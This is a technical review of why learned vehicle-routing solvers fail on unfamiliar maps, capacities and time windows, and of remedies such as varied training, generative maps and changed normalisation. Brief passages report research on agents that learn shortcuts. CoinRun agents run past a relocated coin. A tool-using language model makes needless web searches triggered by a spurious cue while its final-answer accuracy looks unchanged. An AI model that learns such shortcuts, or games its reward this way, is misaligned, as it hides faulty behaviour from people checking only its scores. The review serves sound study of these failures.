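The network has to give the value of every variable. The intended method is to follow the chain from a, which is 1, to find that b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1. Counting the minus signs is a quicker way to find the last variable, which is the only one that appears just once. Its value is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. This chain has two minus signs, so d is 1.

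The researchers trained some networks on the values of only the first five variables in chains of 12, and others on those five plus the last. The extra answers were all correct, but training on them permitted the shortcut and made the networks worse at following the chain, so they did worse on variables just beyond the first five.

The order of learning suggests that the networks count minus signs. In networks trained on all 12 values, accuracy improved on the last variable before almost all the others. Networks first trained on ordinary text did not show this pattern, so the same architecture and the same answers can lead to different rules.

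The counting rule is always right on chains like those in training, but it fails when the format changes, for example when a clause appears twice. In "a = +1; b = −a; b = −a", the value of b is −1, but counting two minus signs gives 1. LEGO is therefore a closer parallel to solvers than a data set with misleading labels would be, because every training answer is correct and the problem lies only in which examples were chosen.

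### Robots that follow the camera

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy, to imitate two sets of demonstrations recorded with a real robot arm. Each set had a different camera position and target object. When the researchers combined the camera position from one set with the instruction from the other, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the task that belonged to the camera position instead.

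Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, raised the success rate to 75%. Each position was now paired with two objects, so the robot needed the instruction to tell which one to pick. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other position raised the success rate to 55%.

Xing and colleagues measure how closely relevant factors u, such as the object, go together with irrelevant factors v, such as the camera position:

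Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a factor in bits, and I is mutual information, how many bits one factor gives about the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no objects or positions, the measure equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the object and position entropies within each of the two sets. With one object and one position per set, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four objects and four positions per set, all equally likely, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure is 1/3.

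Variety within the sets therefore weakens the link, but the mutual information I(u, v) is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera position still reveals which set a scene comes from and so rules out half the objects. Only overlap between the sets, which the third object provided, can remove this information.

More varied training data can also make generalization worse. In a simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 while tying each one to a single task reduced one policy's success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and task to zero. The same could happen with a CVRP generator. The usual settings raise vehicle capacity along with the number of customers, so a training set that mixes those settings would contain no large instances with small vehicles.

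Self-driving networks trained to imitate expert drivers can learn another shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that receive several past camera frames, infer the previous action from them and repeat it. Expert drivers' actions change smoothly, so repeating the last action is nearly always right in the recordings. Using past frames improves a network's score on recorded drives, but the network fails badly when it controls the car, which may stop at a red light and never move again.

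Reinforcement learning should give solvers some protection from this kind of failure, because they train on the partial tours that their own choices produce. A solver trained by imitation learns from an expert's partial tours, just as the cars learn from an expert's driving.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can control how many an agent trains on. Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2018, found that agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and even training on thousands of levels did not fully close the gap. The new levels came from the same generator, so this was ordinary overfitting. A solver that trains on 200 million different maps has little opportunity to overfit in this way.

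In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved it at test time, agents often ran past it to the end while still avoiding the obstacles. The training reward was correct, because it came from reaching the coin, but agents that ran to the end of a training level always reached the coin too.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut in a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use web search and a Python interpreter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless web-index label. They then tested the model on the same maths problems with and without that label.

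On school maths problems, the label raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Anyone who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction about the answer format, raised the search rate from 0% to 9.5% and lowered accuracy more noticeably, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The researchers also varied how often the cue, here the format instruction, appeared with factual questions in training. On harder maths problems, the cue increased searches by 21.7 percentage points when the link was perfect and by 11.7 points when it held in 80% of cases. At 70% and below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But the model still learned the shortcut when one in five cued examples contradicted it, and maps that contradict the habits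 learned in uniform training are much rarer than that.

The model learned no comparable shortcut for Python. When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to the maths problems, the model hardly used Python more on factual questions. During training, it improved a lot on factual questions but hardly at all on maths, so they suggest that a shortcut forms only once a model has learned to use the tool well. The wording of the cue also mattered, since searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points when they attached the programming cues to factual questions instead.

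### The comparison point by point

| | Image classifier | Imitating robot | Tool-using language model | Routing solver trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Labels, usually from people | Recorded demonstrations | Whether the final answer is correct | Length of the solver's own tours |
| Can the signal be wrong? | Yes, through wrong labels | Yes, through poor demonstrations | Yes, if the judge of the answer makes a mistake | No, for the problem as stated |
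| Is new training data free? | No, someone must label it | No, it takes robot time | No, each question needs a known answer | Yes, apart from computing time |
| Is the right answer to a shifted input well defined? | Usually, by human judgement | Usually, by the instruction | Yes for the answer, less so for whether a tool was needed | Yes, though finding it can be expensive |
| Measure of failure | Accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy and rate of needless calls | Optimality gap |
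| Typical failure | Wrong label | Wrong task | Needless call, sometimes a wrong answer | Valid solution that costs too much |

### What is different about solvers

A routing solver learns to minimise tour length, which is also what the user wants to minimise. The tool-using model's reward, by contrast, did not penalise needless searches, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 0.3 points. The same correction would not help a routing solver, because its objective already penalises every unnecessary kilometre. The fault lies in which instances the generator draws, as with the coin in CoinRun. This holds only for the problem as stated, since a haulier who also cares about working hours or traffic would have a different objective.

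A solver can also score its own answers on an unfamiliar map, because it needs only the coordinates to calculate a tour's length. It can build 1,280 tours and keep the shortest. A classifier that makes 1,280 guesses about a cow on a beach has no comparable way to find the right one. But the solver can't tell from a tour's length how much shorter the best possible tour would be.

A failing routing solver usually still returns a valid solution, and even a bad one is far better than chance. For 1,000 cities placed uniformly at random, a random tour has a length of about 520, the optimal tour about 23, and POMO's tours a little over 32. The stars-and-moons classifier, by contrast, fell to chance. A simple heuristic is therefore a more useful baseline for solvers than chance.

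A failure can be harder to notice when the answer is still valid. A driver can follow a route that is 30% too long without seeing anything wrong, and the waste would show only in comparison with a better solver's route. This makes a bad route more like a needless web search than a wrong label.

Every map, however strange, has a well-defined optimal tour length, so nobody has to decide what the solver should have done. The language experiments lack this advantage when they change a sentence's meaning or leave it vague.

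### What is the same

In all these cases, good results on tests like the training data conceal the problem. A small regression experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how little such results can reveal. They drew 1,000 values of x between 0 and 1, and trained networks to predict

f₁(x) = 1.5x⁵ + 2x

with some random noise added. In this range, f₁ never differs by more than about 0.12 from f₂(x) = 1.5x⁴ + 2x. At x = 2, however, f₁ is 52 and f₂ is 28.

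Three networks fitted the training range equally well, with an error about the size of the noise. They differed only in an extra input, which was always 0 for the first network, x⁴ for the second and x⁵ for the third. For x between 1 and 2, outside the training range, their errors relative to f₁ were 18.1, 9.1 and 0.24. The extra inputs added no information beyond x, but they changed which curve the network followed outside the training range. This test requires extrapolation, as does testing a solver on a map with more cities than it was trained on, so a large error need not mean that a network relied on a misleading cue.

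A better score on the training distribution can come with a worse score elsewhere. Past camera frames improved the self-driving networks' predictions on recorded drives but made their driving worse. The largest OLMo 2 model was the best at completing facts in the usual structure and the worst in the borrowed one. Similarly, the larger CycleFormer beat the smaller one on uniform maps but lost to it on drilling maps. A firm that picks the solver with the smaller gap on uniform instances could therefore end up with the one that does worse on its real deliveries.

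### How far the analogy holds

There is good evidence that solvers follow the general pattern of shortcut learning. They do well on new uniform instances but much worse on some others, even where the same architecture can do well after different training. For example, the POMO network trained on the TSP did well at a vehicle capacity of 500.

There is less evidence about which cues solvers use. The closest counterpart to adding a label to a maths problem is enlarging the coordinates around the current city, which hardly changes the best route. LEHD's performance recovers after this change, which shows that it depends on the coordinates about as clearly as the label test shows that a model depends on a cue. The

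 recovery doesn't show whether LEHD had learned a misleading rule about distance. LEHD also learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the corresponding test of POMO was less well controlled.

For most other cues, including the nearest neighbour, there is still little evidence for the analogy. It rests mainly on poor results on new maps, which do not show which cue the solver used. The pneumonia network's poor results in new hospitals could also have had many causes, such as different patients or scanners. The shortcut explanation became convincing when researchers found that the network could distinguish between the hospitals almost perfectly.

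## What reduces the losses, and what does that show about their cause?

Researchers have tried to repair learned solvers by changing the training instances or by changing the network. A successful repair also says something about what was wrong, as long as only one thing changed. Four explanations for the losses are in play, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | What should happen |
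|---|---|
| The solver learned a shortcut from narrow training data | The same network does well after training on more varied instances |
| The numbers inside the network shift on unfamiliar instances | Better normalisation helps, even with the same training data |
| The architecture cannot represent a good rule for old and new instances together | Varied training helps little, or does as much harm on the old instances as good on the new ones |
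| The new instances are harder for every solver | Other learned solvers fail on them too, and retraining hardly helps |

The same loss can have more than one cause. A shortcut depends on both training data that permit it and a network that tends to learn it, so changing either could remove it.

### Training on several kinds of map

The obvious remedy is to mix several kinds of map in the training data. Jiang (2024), in *Learning Generalizable Heuristics for Solving Vehicle Routing Problem under Distribution Shift*, argues that treating all the instances alike may still leave large losses on a small group of unusual ones. His alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation, which sorts the training instances into groups and minimises the loss of the worst group:

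minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. Training alternates between updating the parameters and updating a weight for each group. The usual algorithm multiplies the weight of group g by e^(η·L_g), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.02 and 0.10, one update with η = 10 changes their weights to 0.31 and 0.69.

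Of the two invented policies compared earlier, training on the average favoured A despite its very long tours on rare maps, but training on the worst group favours B, however rare those maps are.

The choice of loss matters more here than in ordinary training. If the loss were tour length, the worst group would be whichever has the longest tours. Optimal tours of uniform 50-city maps are almost three times as long as those of the drilling maps that Li and Zhang built, so uniform maps would get most of the weight even if the solver found the optimal tour for each one. The loss therefore needs to measure tour length relative to a reference, such as the length of another solver's tour.

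Jiang reports better results on both the typical and the unusual instances. His full method also uses a convolutional network to extract features from the layout of the map, so its overall results also reflect a change of architecture. The method requires group labels for the training instances but not for the test instances. Because such labels are often hard to get, his later methods do without them. One searches for local patterns that different maps share, and another trains several sub-policies and penalises similarity between them.

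Another method, adaptive multi-distribution knowledge distillation (AMDKD, 2022), trains a separate teacher network on each of several distributions, then trains one student network to match the teachers' probabilities. If a teacher gives three cities probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns to reproduce all three numbers, not just to pick the most likely city. The method is adaptive because the student trains more on the distributions where it performs poorly.

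In the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, the student based on POMO performs almost as well on unfamiliar TSP maps as on uniform ones. Its gap is 1.02% on uniform maps and averages 1.06% over the nine other map families, while ordinary POMO's gap rises from 0.88% to 1.79%. The student trained on only three distributions, so it probably learned a better general rule rather than just a few more patterns.

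The student based on AM did much worse, with a gap of 3.84% on uniform maps and 12.74% on clustered ones. Training on several distributions therefore does not guarantee robustness. The benchmark includes no ordinary AM for comparison, so it is unclear whether distillation helped this network.

### Generated maps and a test that holds size fixed

Researchers often test solvers on real maps from the TSPLIB library, but those maps differ from the training maps in size as well as layout. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.907 between a TSPLIB map's size and the gap of a solver trained on 50 cities. A poor average on TSPLIB is therefore weak evidence that a solver struggles with unusual layouts.

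The TSPLib50 test set is meant to separate the effects of layout and size. Each of its 10,000 maps consists of 50 points drawn at random from a TSPLIB map, so the layout is realistic and the size is the same as in training. But the sampling destroys fine detail. In a drilling map with 280 holes, a given pair of holes facing each other across parallel rows appears in only about 3% of samples. TSPLib50 therefore tests broad features such as clusters and empty areas, but is a poor test of the parallel rows that trap greedy solvers.

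Li and colleagues then took an AM network trained on uniform maps and continued its training in three ways:

- on more uniform maps
- with a hardness-adaptive curriculum (HAC), which moves the cities of each uniform map slightly in the direction that makes the solver do worse, and gives hard maps more weight
- with their own method, COGS (Combinatorial Optimization with Generative Sampling), which applies the same curriculum to maps from a generative model

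The generative model is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress maps into short lists of numbers and rebuild the maps from those lists. It can then generate new maps from random lists. The researchers trained it on maps with uniform clusters of various sizes, but it also produced mixtures of tight clusters and scattered cities.

On TSPLib50, the average gap was 2.50% after extra training on uniform maps, 1.82% with HAC and 1.83% with COGS. The differences were much larger on the 0.5% of maps where each solver did worst, with gaps of 33.2%, 13.4% and 9.9% respectively. All figures are averages over five training runs. The network that saw only uniform maps also had extra training, a control that Li and Zhang's fine-tuning experiment lacked, so the improvement must come from the choice and weighting of training maps.

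HAC changed the maps only slightly, shifting coordinates by an average of about 0.08 and a median of 0.02 in a square of side 1, but it accounts for about 85% of the improvement from uniform training to COGS on the worst 0.5% of maps. Training on slightly harder versions of ordinary maps apparently corrected many of the worst mistakes.

Li and colleagues credit the generative model with most of COGS's advantage over HAC. Their own ablations, which remove one component at a time, give it less credit:

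| Training maps | Worst 1% | Worst 0.5% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with HAC | 11.1% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| Hand-designed clusters, with HAC | 9.4% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| Generated, without HAC | 9.2% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Generated, with HAC (COGS) | 8.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

Training directly on the hand-designed clusters gives about two thirds of the improvement over HAC on the worst 0.5% of maps. The generative model adds another 1.2 points, but the standard deviation between runs without it is 0.8 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from simply including clustered maps in training.

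COGS reduces the losses but does not eliminate them. On the worst 1% of maps from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, the gap is 220% with HAC and 70% with COGS. Li and colleagues also tested maps with all the cities along a diagonal, which have a lot of empty space but no separate clusters. The average gap there was 3.90% with HAC and 2.97% with COGS, both well above the TSPLib50 averages, so these losses can occur without distinct clusters.

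### Drawing the capacity at random

Luo and colleagues kept the maps uniform and varied only the vehicle capacity, drawing a whole number from 10 to 500 for each training instance. They trained a version of LEHD by imitation on a million instances solved by HGS. They also tested adding three groups of expert layers to the network, with each group handling a third of the capacity range.

| Capacity | Best earlier solver at this capacity | Trained at 50 only | Random capacities | Random capacities and experts |
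|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.47% | 45.64% | 1.88% | 1.54% |
| 50 | 3.25% | 3.72% | 4.51% | 3.82% |
| 100 | 3.48% | 4.21% | 4.69% | 3.67% |
| 200 | 4.18% | 3.62% | 2.25% | 1.49% |
| 300 | 5.78% | 5.61% | 1.28% | 0.87% |
| 400 | 4.92% | 5.36% | 1.03% | 0.75% |
| 500 | 6.82% | 7.29% | 1.25% | 0.87% |
| Average | 5.13% | 10.78% | 2.41% | 1.86% |

The first column of gaps is a demanding comparison, because it picks a different solver for different capacities. (Luo and colleagues' text gives its average as 3.71%, but the seven gaps average 5.13%.)

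Randomizing the training capacities alone reduced the average gap from 10.78% to 2.41%. An ordinary LEHD-type network can therefore represent a rule that works at capacities of both 10 and 500, but it failed to learn one because every training instance had a capacity of 50. This answers, for a different architecture, a question that the earlier comparison with a TSP-trained POMO left open.

The results also suggest that extreme capacities are not inherently harder. After training on the whole range, the network does worst at capacities of 50 and 100 and best at 300 and above. The original network had one of its smallest gaps at 50 because it had trained at that capacity.

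Training on random capacities did worsen results by 0.8 points at a capacity of 50. Luo and colleagues suggest that different capacities pull the network's parameters in conflicting directions. Another possible reason is too little training on small capacities, since fewer than one in five training instances had a capacity of 100 or less. The experts recovered most of the loss, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Instances with capacities of 10, 50 and 100 all go to the same expert, and each instance also passes through three more attention layers, so some of the gain could come from a deeper network.

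Drawing a new random capacity for each training instance worked better than giving all the instances in a batch the same one.

Luo and colleagues then applied the idea to time windows, this time with POMO and reinforcement learning. Training on windows of varied width reduced the average gap over seven test widths from 19.58% to 12.14%, and adding experts reduced it to 11.58%. At the original width, however, varied training raised the gap from 11.39% to 12.37%. The pattern is the same as for capacity, but the remaining gap is much larger. The short training run may explain the larger gap, so the result doesn't show that POMO can't represent a better rule.

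Some earlier researchers used meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that adapt well after a little training on a new distribution. Luo and colleagues mention one such solver trained at capacities of 10, 30 and 40. They accept that it generalises better than solvers trained at a single capacity, but point out that its training never includes extremes such as 500. If a solver does well only after extra training on new instances, its results show how easily it can learn a new rule, but are weaker evidence about the rule it had before.

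### Changing the normalisation and keeping the data

Yi and colleagues made the opposite change. They trained POMO on uniform instances only, with the standard capacity, and replaced its normalisation layers.

A normalisation layer subtracts an average from the network's internal numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. POMO uses instance normalisation, which calculates the average and standard deviation for each of the 128 features over all the cities of one map. Layer normalisation calculates them over the 128 features of one city. Batch normalisation calculates them for each feature over all the maps in a training batch, and at test time it normally uses averages stored during training.

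Yi and colleagues' MixNorm combines all three. For a city with internal vector x:

mix(x) = g₁·IN(x) + g₂·LN(x) + g₃·BN(x)

MixNorm(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·mix(x)

IN, LN and BN are the three normalised versions of the vector. For each city, a small learned layer uses that city's vector and the map's average vector to set the weights g₁, g₂ and g₃, which add up to 1. The learned number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the original vector remains.

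MixNorm reduces POMO's average gap across 11 families of changed CVRP instances from 3.17% to 0.88%. About half of that drop comes from two of the 64 settings, the thin ring and the narrow, uneven bands. In both settings, the original POMO's routes are about 48% longer than the MixNorm version's. The gap on standard instances hardly changes (−0.93% to −1.03%).

Mixing turns out to be a minor part of the remedy:

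| Normalisation in POMO | Average | Rings | Stripes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (original) | 3.17% | 7.11% | 8.30% | 8.34% |
| Layer | 1.76% | −0.38% | 2.25% | 5.79% |
| None | 1.41% | −0.61% | 2.01% | 4.35% |
| Batch | 1.06% | −0.76% | 1.24% | 4.19% |
| MixNorm | 0.88% | −0.87% | 1.13% | 3.36% |

Switching to ordinary batch normalisation achieves 92% of the improvement, and removing normalisation achieves 77%. Yi and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from mixing itself. But a mixture with fixed, equal weights has an average gap of 1.20%, which is worse than batch normalisation alone. When they trained the MixNorm network three more times, it also did slightly worse each time than the single batch-normalised network on rings and on changed demands. The table shows most clearly that instance normalisation was hurting performance.

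A simple calculation suggests why. If a feature records only a customer's demand as a fraction of capacity, customers who want 2, 4 and 6 crates have values of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 at a capacity of 50, and 0.008, 0.016 and 0.024 at a capacity of 250. Instance normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which removes the difference in capacity. The decoder can't easily recover that difference, because it receives remaining capacity as a fraction that starts at 1 for every vehicle. Real features mix demands with coordinates, so some information about capacity remains, but less than when normalisation uses stored averages.

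The same thing happens to positions. After instance normalisation, a feature that records only the east-west coordinate has the same spread whether the cities fill the square or a narrow strip. INViT also enlarges its neighbourhoods, but by the same factor in both directions, which preserves their shape.

This reverses the usual explanation, which is that a network fails because its internal averages drift away from their training values. Instance normalisation prevents that drift almost completely, yet the network that uses it loses the most. Yi and colleagues' measurements fit this: on the changed instances where MixNorm helped most, the average city vector hardly moved in POMO but moved a lot in the MixNorm network. The POMO result is nearly guaranteed, though, because its instance normalisation sets each feature's average to a learned constant on every map.

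By contrast, Joshi and colleagues found that batch normalisation with stored averages did worse than no normalisation on larger maps. Stored averages may preserve useful information when the layout or capacity changes but cause trouble when the number of cities changes. However, the two studies used different networks, which could also explain the difference.

The width of time windows is a clear exception to MixNorm's success. When Yi and colleagues changed it, the MixNorm version of POMO had a gap of 12.55%, compared with 7.73% for the original, even though MixNorm did slightly better on standard instances (3.19% compared with 3.57%). This may be because lengthening every window shifts a feature by a similar amount for all customers, and instance normalisation would subtract most of that shift before it could affect later layers. If so, removing information about the whole instance sometimes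 makes the network more robust.

It is also unclear how the baseline, the original POMO, was trained. Yi and colleagues write that they used the developers' released networks for all their comparisons, but they also describe POMO as trained under identical conditions. If the original POMO was a released network, some of its extreme failures could come from that particular training run. This uncertainty does not affect the comparisons between the other normalisations.

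### Does the decoder need to do more?

Because POMO encodes the map only once, its city vectors must contain everything its light decoder will need at any point in the tour. BQ and LEHD avoid this by processing the remaining cities again at each step. Huang and colleagues introduced ReLD in 2025, and Ba and colleagues list it as an attempt to keep the light decoder but strengthen it so that it generalises better. Like POMO, ReLD is trained by reinforcement learning, so comparing the two separates the effect of the decoder from that of the training method better than comparing POMO with LEHD does.

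A heavy decoder does not prevent losses by itself. Luo and colleagues' network has one, but its gap at a capacity of 10 was 45.64% until they varied the training data. At a capacity of 500, its gap was 7.29%, compared with 34.12% for POMO, but the decoder may not explain this difference because the network also learned by imitation.

MixNorm helps to separate these influences. At a capacity of 250 in Yi and colleagues' benchmark, POMO's gap is 27.46% and LEHD's is 5.60%. Changing only POMO's normalisation reduces its gap to 8.75%, which closes about 86% of the distance between the two solvers. Most of LEHD's advantage at this capacity therefore doesn't require a heavy decoder or imitation. The same change would help BQ and LEHD less, because their small encoders have few places to apply MixNorm, as Yi and colleagues point out.

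### Comparing new data with a new network

The effects of new data and new normalisation can be compared directly on vehicle capacity, because Yi and colleagues tested solvers with each remedy on the same instances:

| Capacity | POMO | POMO with MixNorm | AMDKD-POMO | LEHD | LEHD, random capacities and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.88% | 2.47% | 4.12% | 4.37% | 1.97% |
| 50 | −0.93% | −1.03% | −0.83% | 2.77% | 0.69% |
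| 80 | 1.98% | 1.31% | 2.45% | 3.23% | 2.75% |
| 120 | 5.86% | 2.66% | 5.62% | 3.25% | 1.58% |
| 200 | 18.04% | 5.13% | 8.99% | 2.80% | 0.11% |
| 250 | 27.46% | 8.75% | 11.69% | 5.60% | 0.82% |

When capacity increases from 50 to 250, the gap rises by 28.4 points for POMO, 9.8 points with MixNorm, and only 0.1 points for the version of LEHD trained on random capacities. Better normalisation thus removes about two thirds of POMO's loss at this capacity, and varied training might remove the substantial loss that remains. No one in these studies trained POMO on random capacities with both kinds of normalisation, which would show how far the two remedies overlap.

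AMDKD-POMO was trained on varied map layouts, yet surprisingly its gap at a capacity of 250 is less than half of POMO's. Training on several layouts may make a network rely less on shortcuts that also fail when the capacity changes. Other differences between the two training runs could also explain the smaller gap.

Varying one property of the training data does not guarantee robustness to changes in another. LEHD trained on random capacities is more than two points better than ordinary LEHD on standard instances, but across the nine map families it does better on six and worse on three.

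### Which explanations survive

Narrow training data is the best-supported cause of the losses on unfamiliar layouts at a fixed size. When COGS and HAC changed the training data but kept the architecture and the amount of extra training fixed, the worst failures shrank. Adversarial training and fine-tuning on drilling maps had similar effects. But narrow data is not the only cause, because changing POMO's normalisation removed most of its loss on rings and stripes without any new maps.

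That result is consistent with shortcut learning. Training on uniform instances barely constrains how the network handles a thin ring, so the network's design influences which rule it learns. The original POMO and its MixNorm version perform about equally well on standard instances, but their results differ enormously on others. However, information lost in normalisation could produce the same results without any spurious cue, so the success of a new normalisation layer can't show that POMO relied on one.

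For changes in capacity, narrow training data again explains a large part of the loss, and instance normalisation makes the loss worse in POMO. Luo and colleagues' results rule out a lack of representational power as the cause in the LEHD architecture, but they don't show whether the network learned a shortcut or simply failed to extrapolate. Training on random capacities weakens any misleading link between demand fractions and route length, but it also exposes the network to every capacity in the test.

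The cause is less clear for problems with time windows. Varied training reduces the losses, so narrow training data contributes to them, but POMO's average gap remains around 12%, and MixNorm worsens the loss from changed window widths. Undertraining and the limits of the architecture may also contribute.

None of these remedies is a good test of what causes the losses on larger instances. LEHD recovers after projection with no change to its weights, which suggests that the scale or position of the coordinates caused its losses. Most of POMO's remaining gap of about 30% has no established cause.

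The evidence least supports the explanation that the new instances are harder for every solver. Other learned solvers do well on the thin ring and the narrow bands, and loose capacities become the easiest ones after suitable training. Greater difficulty could still explain part of the remaining gap on the hardest TSPLib50 maps, where no solver in Li and colleagues' comparison did well.

### Does reinforcement learning itself matter?

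Reinforcement learning does not appear to be the main cause of the losses. A network that Luo and colleagues trained by imitation failed at a capacity of 10, just as reinforcement learning solvers did at 500, and varied training helped under both methods. POMO with MixNorm was also fairly robust, even though it was trained by reinforcement learning on uniform instances.

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to train on varied instances, because new maps and capacities need no solved examples. But its feedback is less detailed than that of supervised learning, which may make a solver slower to learn from rare instances. None of these studies trained the same network on the same varied instances by both methods, so they can't show how much this matters.

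### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Training | Running time | Gap on the original instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMDKD-POMO | Several teachers, then a student | Similar to POMO's | TSP: 1.02%, compared with POMO's 0.88% |
| COGS | A generative model, then a few hours on one GPU at most | Unchanged, same solver network | Not among the main results |
| Random capacities | A million solved instances | Unchanged, same solver network | 4.51%, up from 3.72% |
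| Random capacities and experts | The same, with a larger network | 8.1 seconds, compared with LEHD's 4.4 | 3.82%, up from 3.72% |
| MixNorm | About 91 hours on one GPU for the CVRP | 2.3 seconds, compared with POMO's 2.0 | −1.03%, down from −0.93% |

The times in seconds are averages for solving one family of CVRP test instances. The amounts of training are not directly comparable, because COGS starts from a trained solver and MixNorm trains one from scratch. The solver that uses random capacities and experts does slightly worse on standard instances than Luo and colleagues' own network trained only at a capacity of 50, but it clearly beats ordinary LEHD in Yi and colleagues' benchmark. Jiang criticises AMDKD for its long training and for depending on distributions that someone must choose in advance, which is often impractical. Training on random capacities has a milder version of the second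 problem, since the user must know the range of capacities.

MixNorm requires no such knowledge, and it slightly reduces POMO's gap on standard instances. That reduction alone is not enough reason to choose it, because in the time-window results, the version with the smaller gap on standard windows did worse when their width changed.
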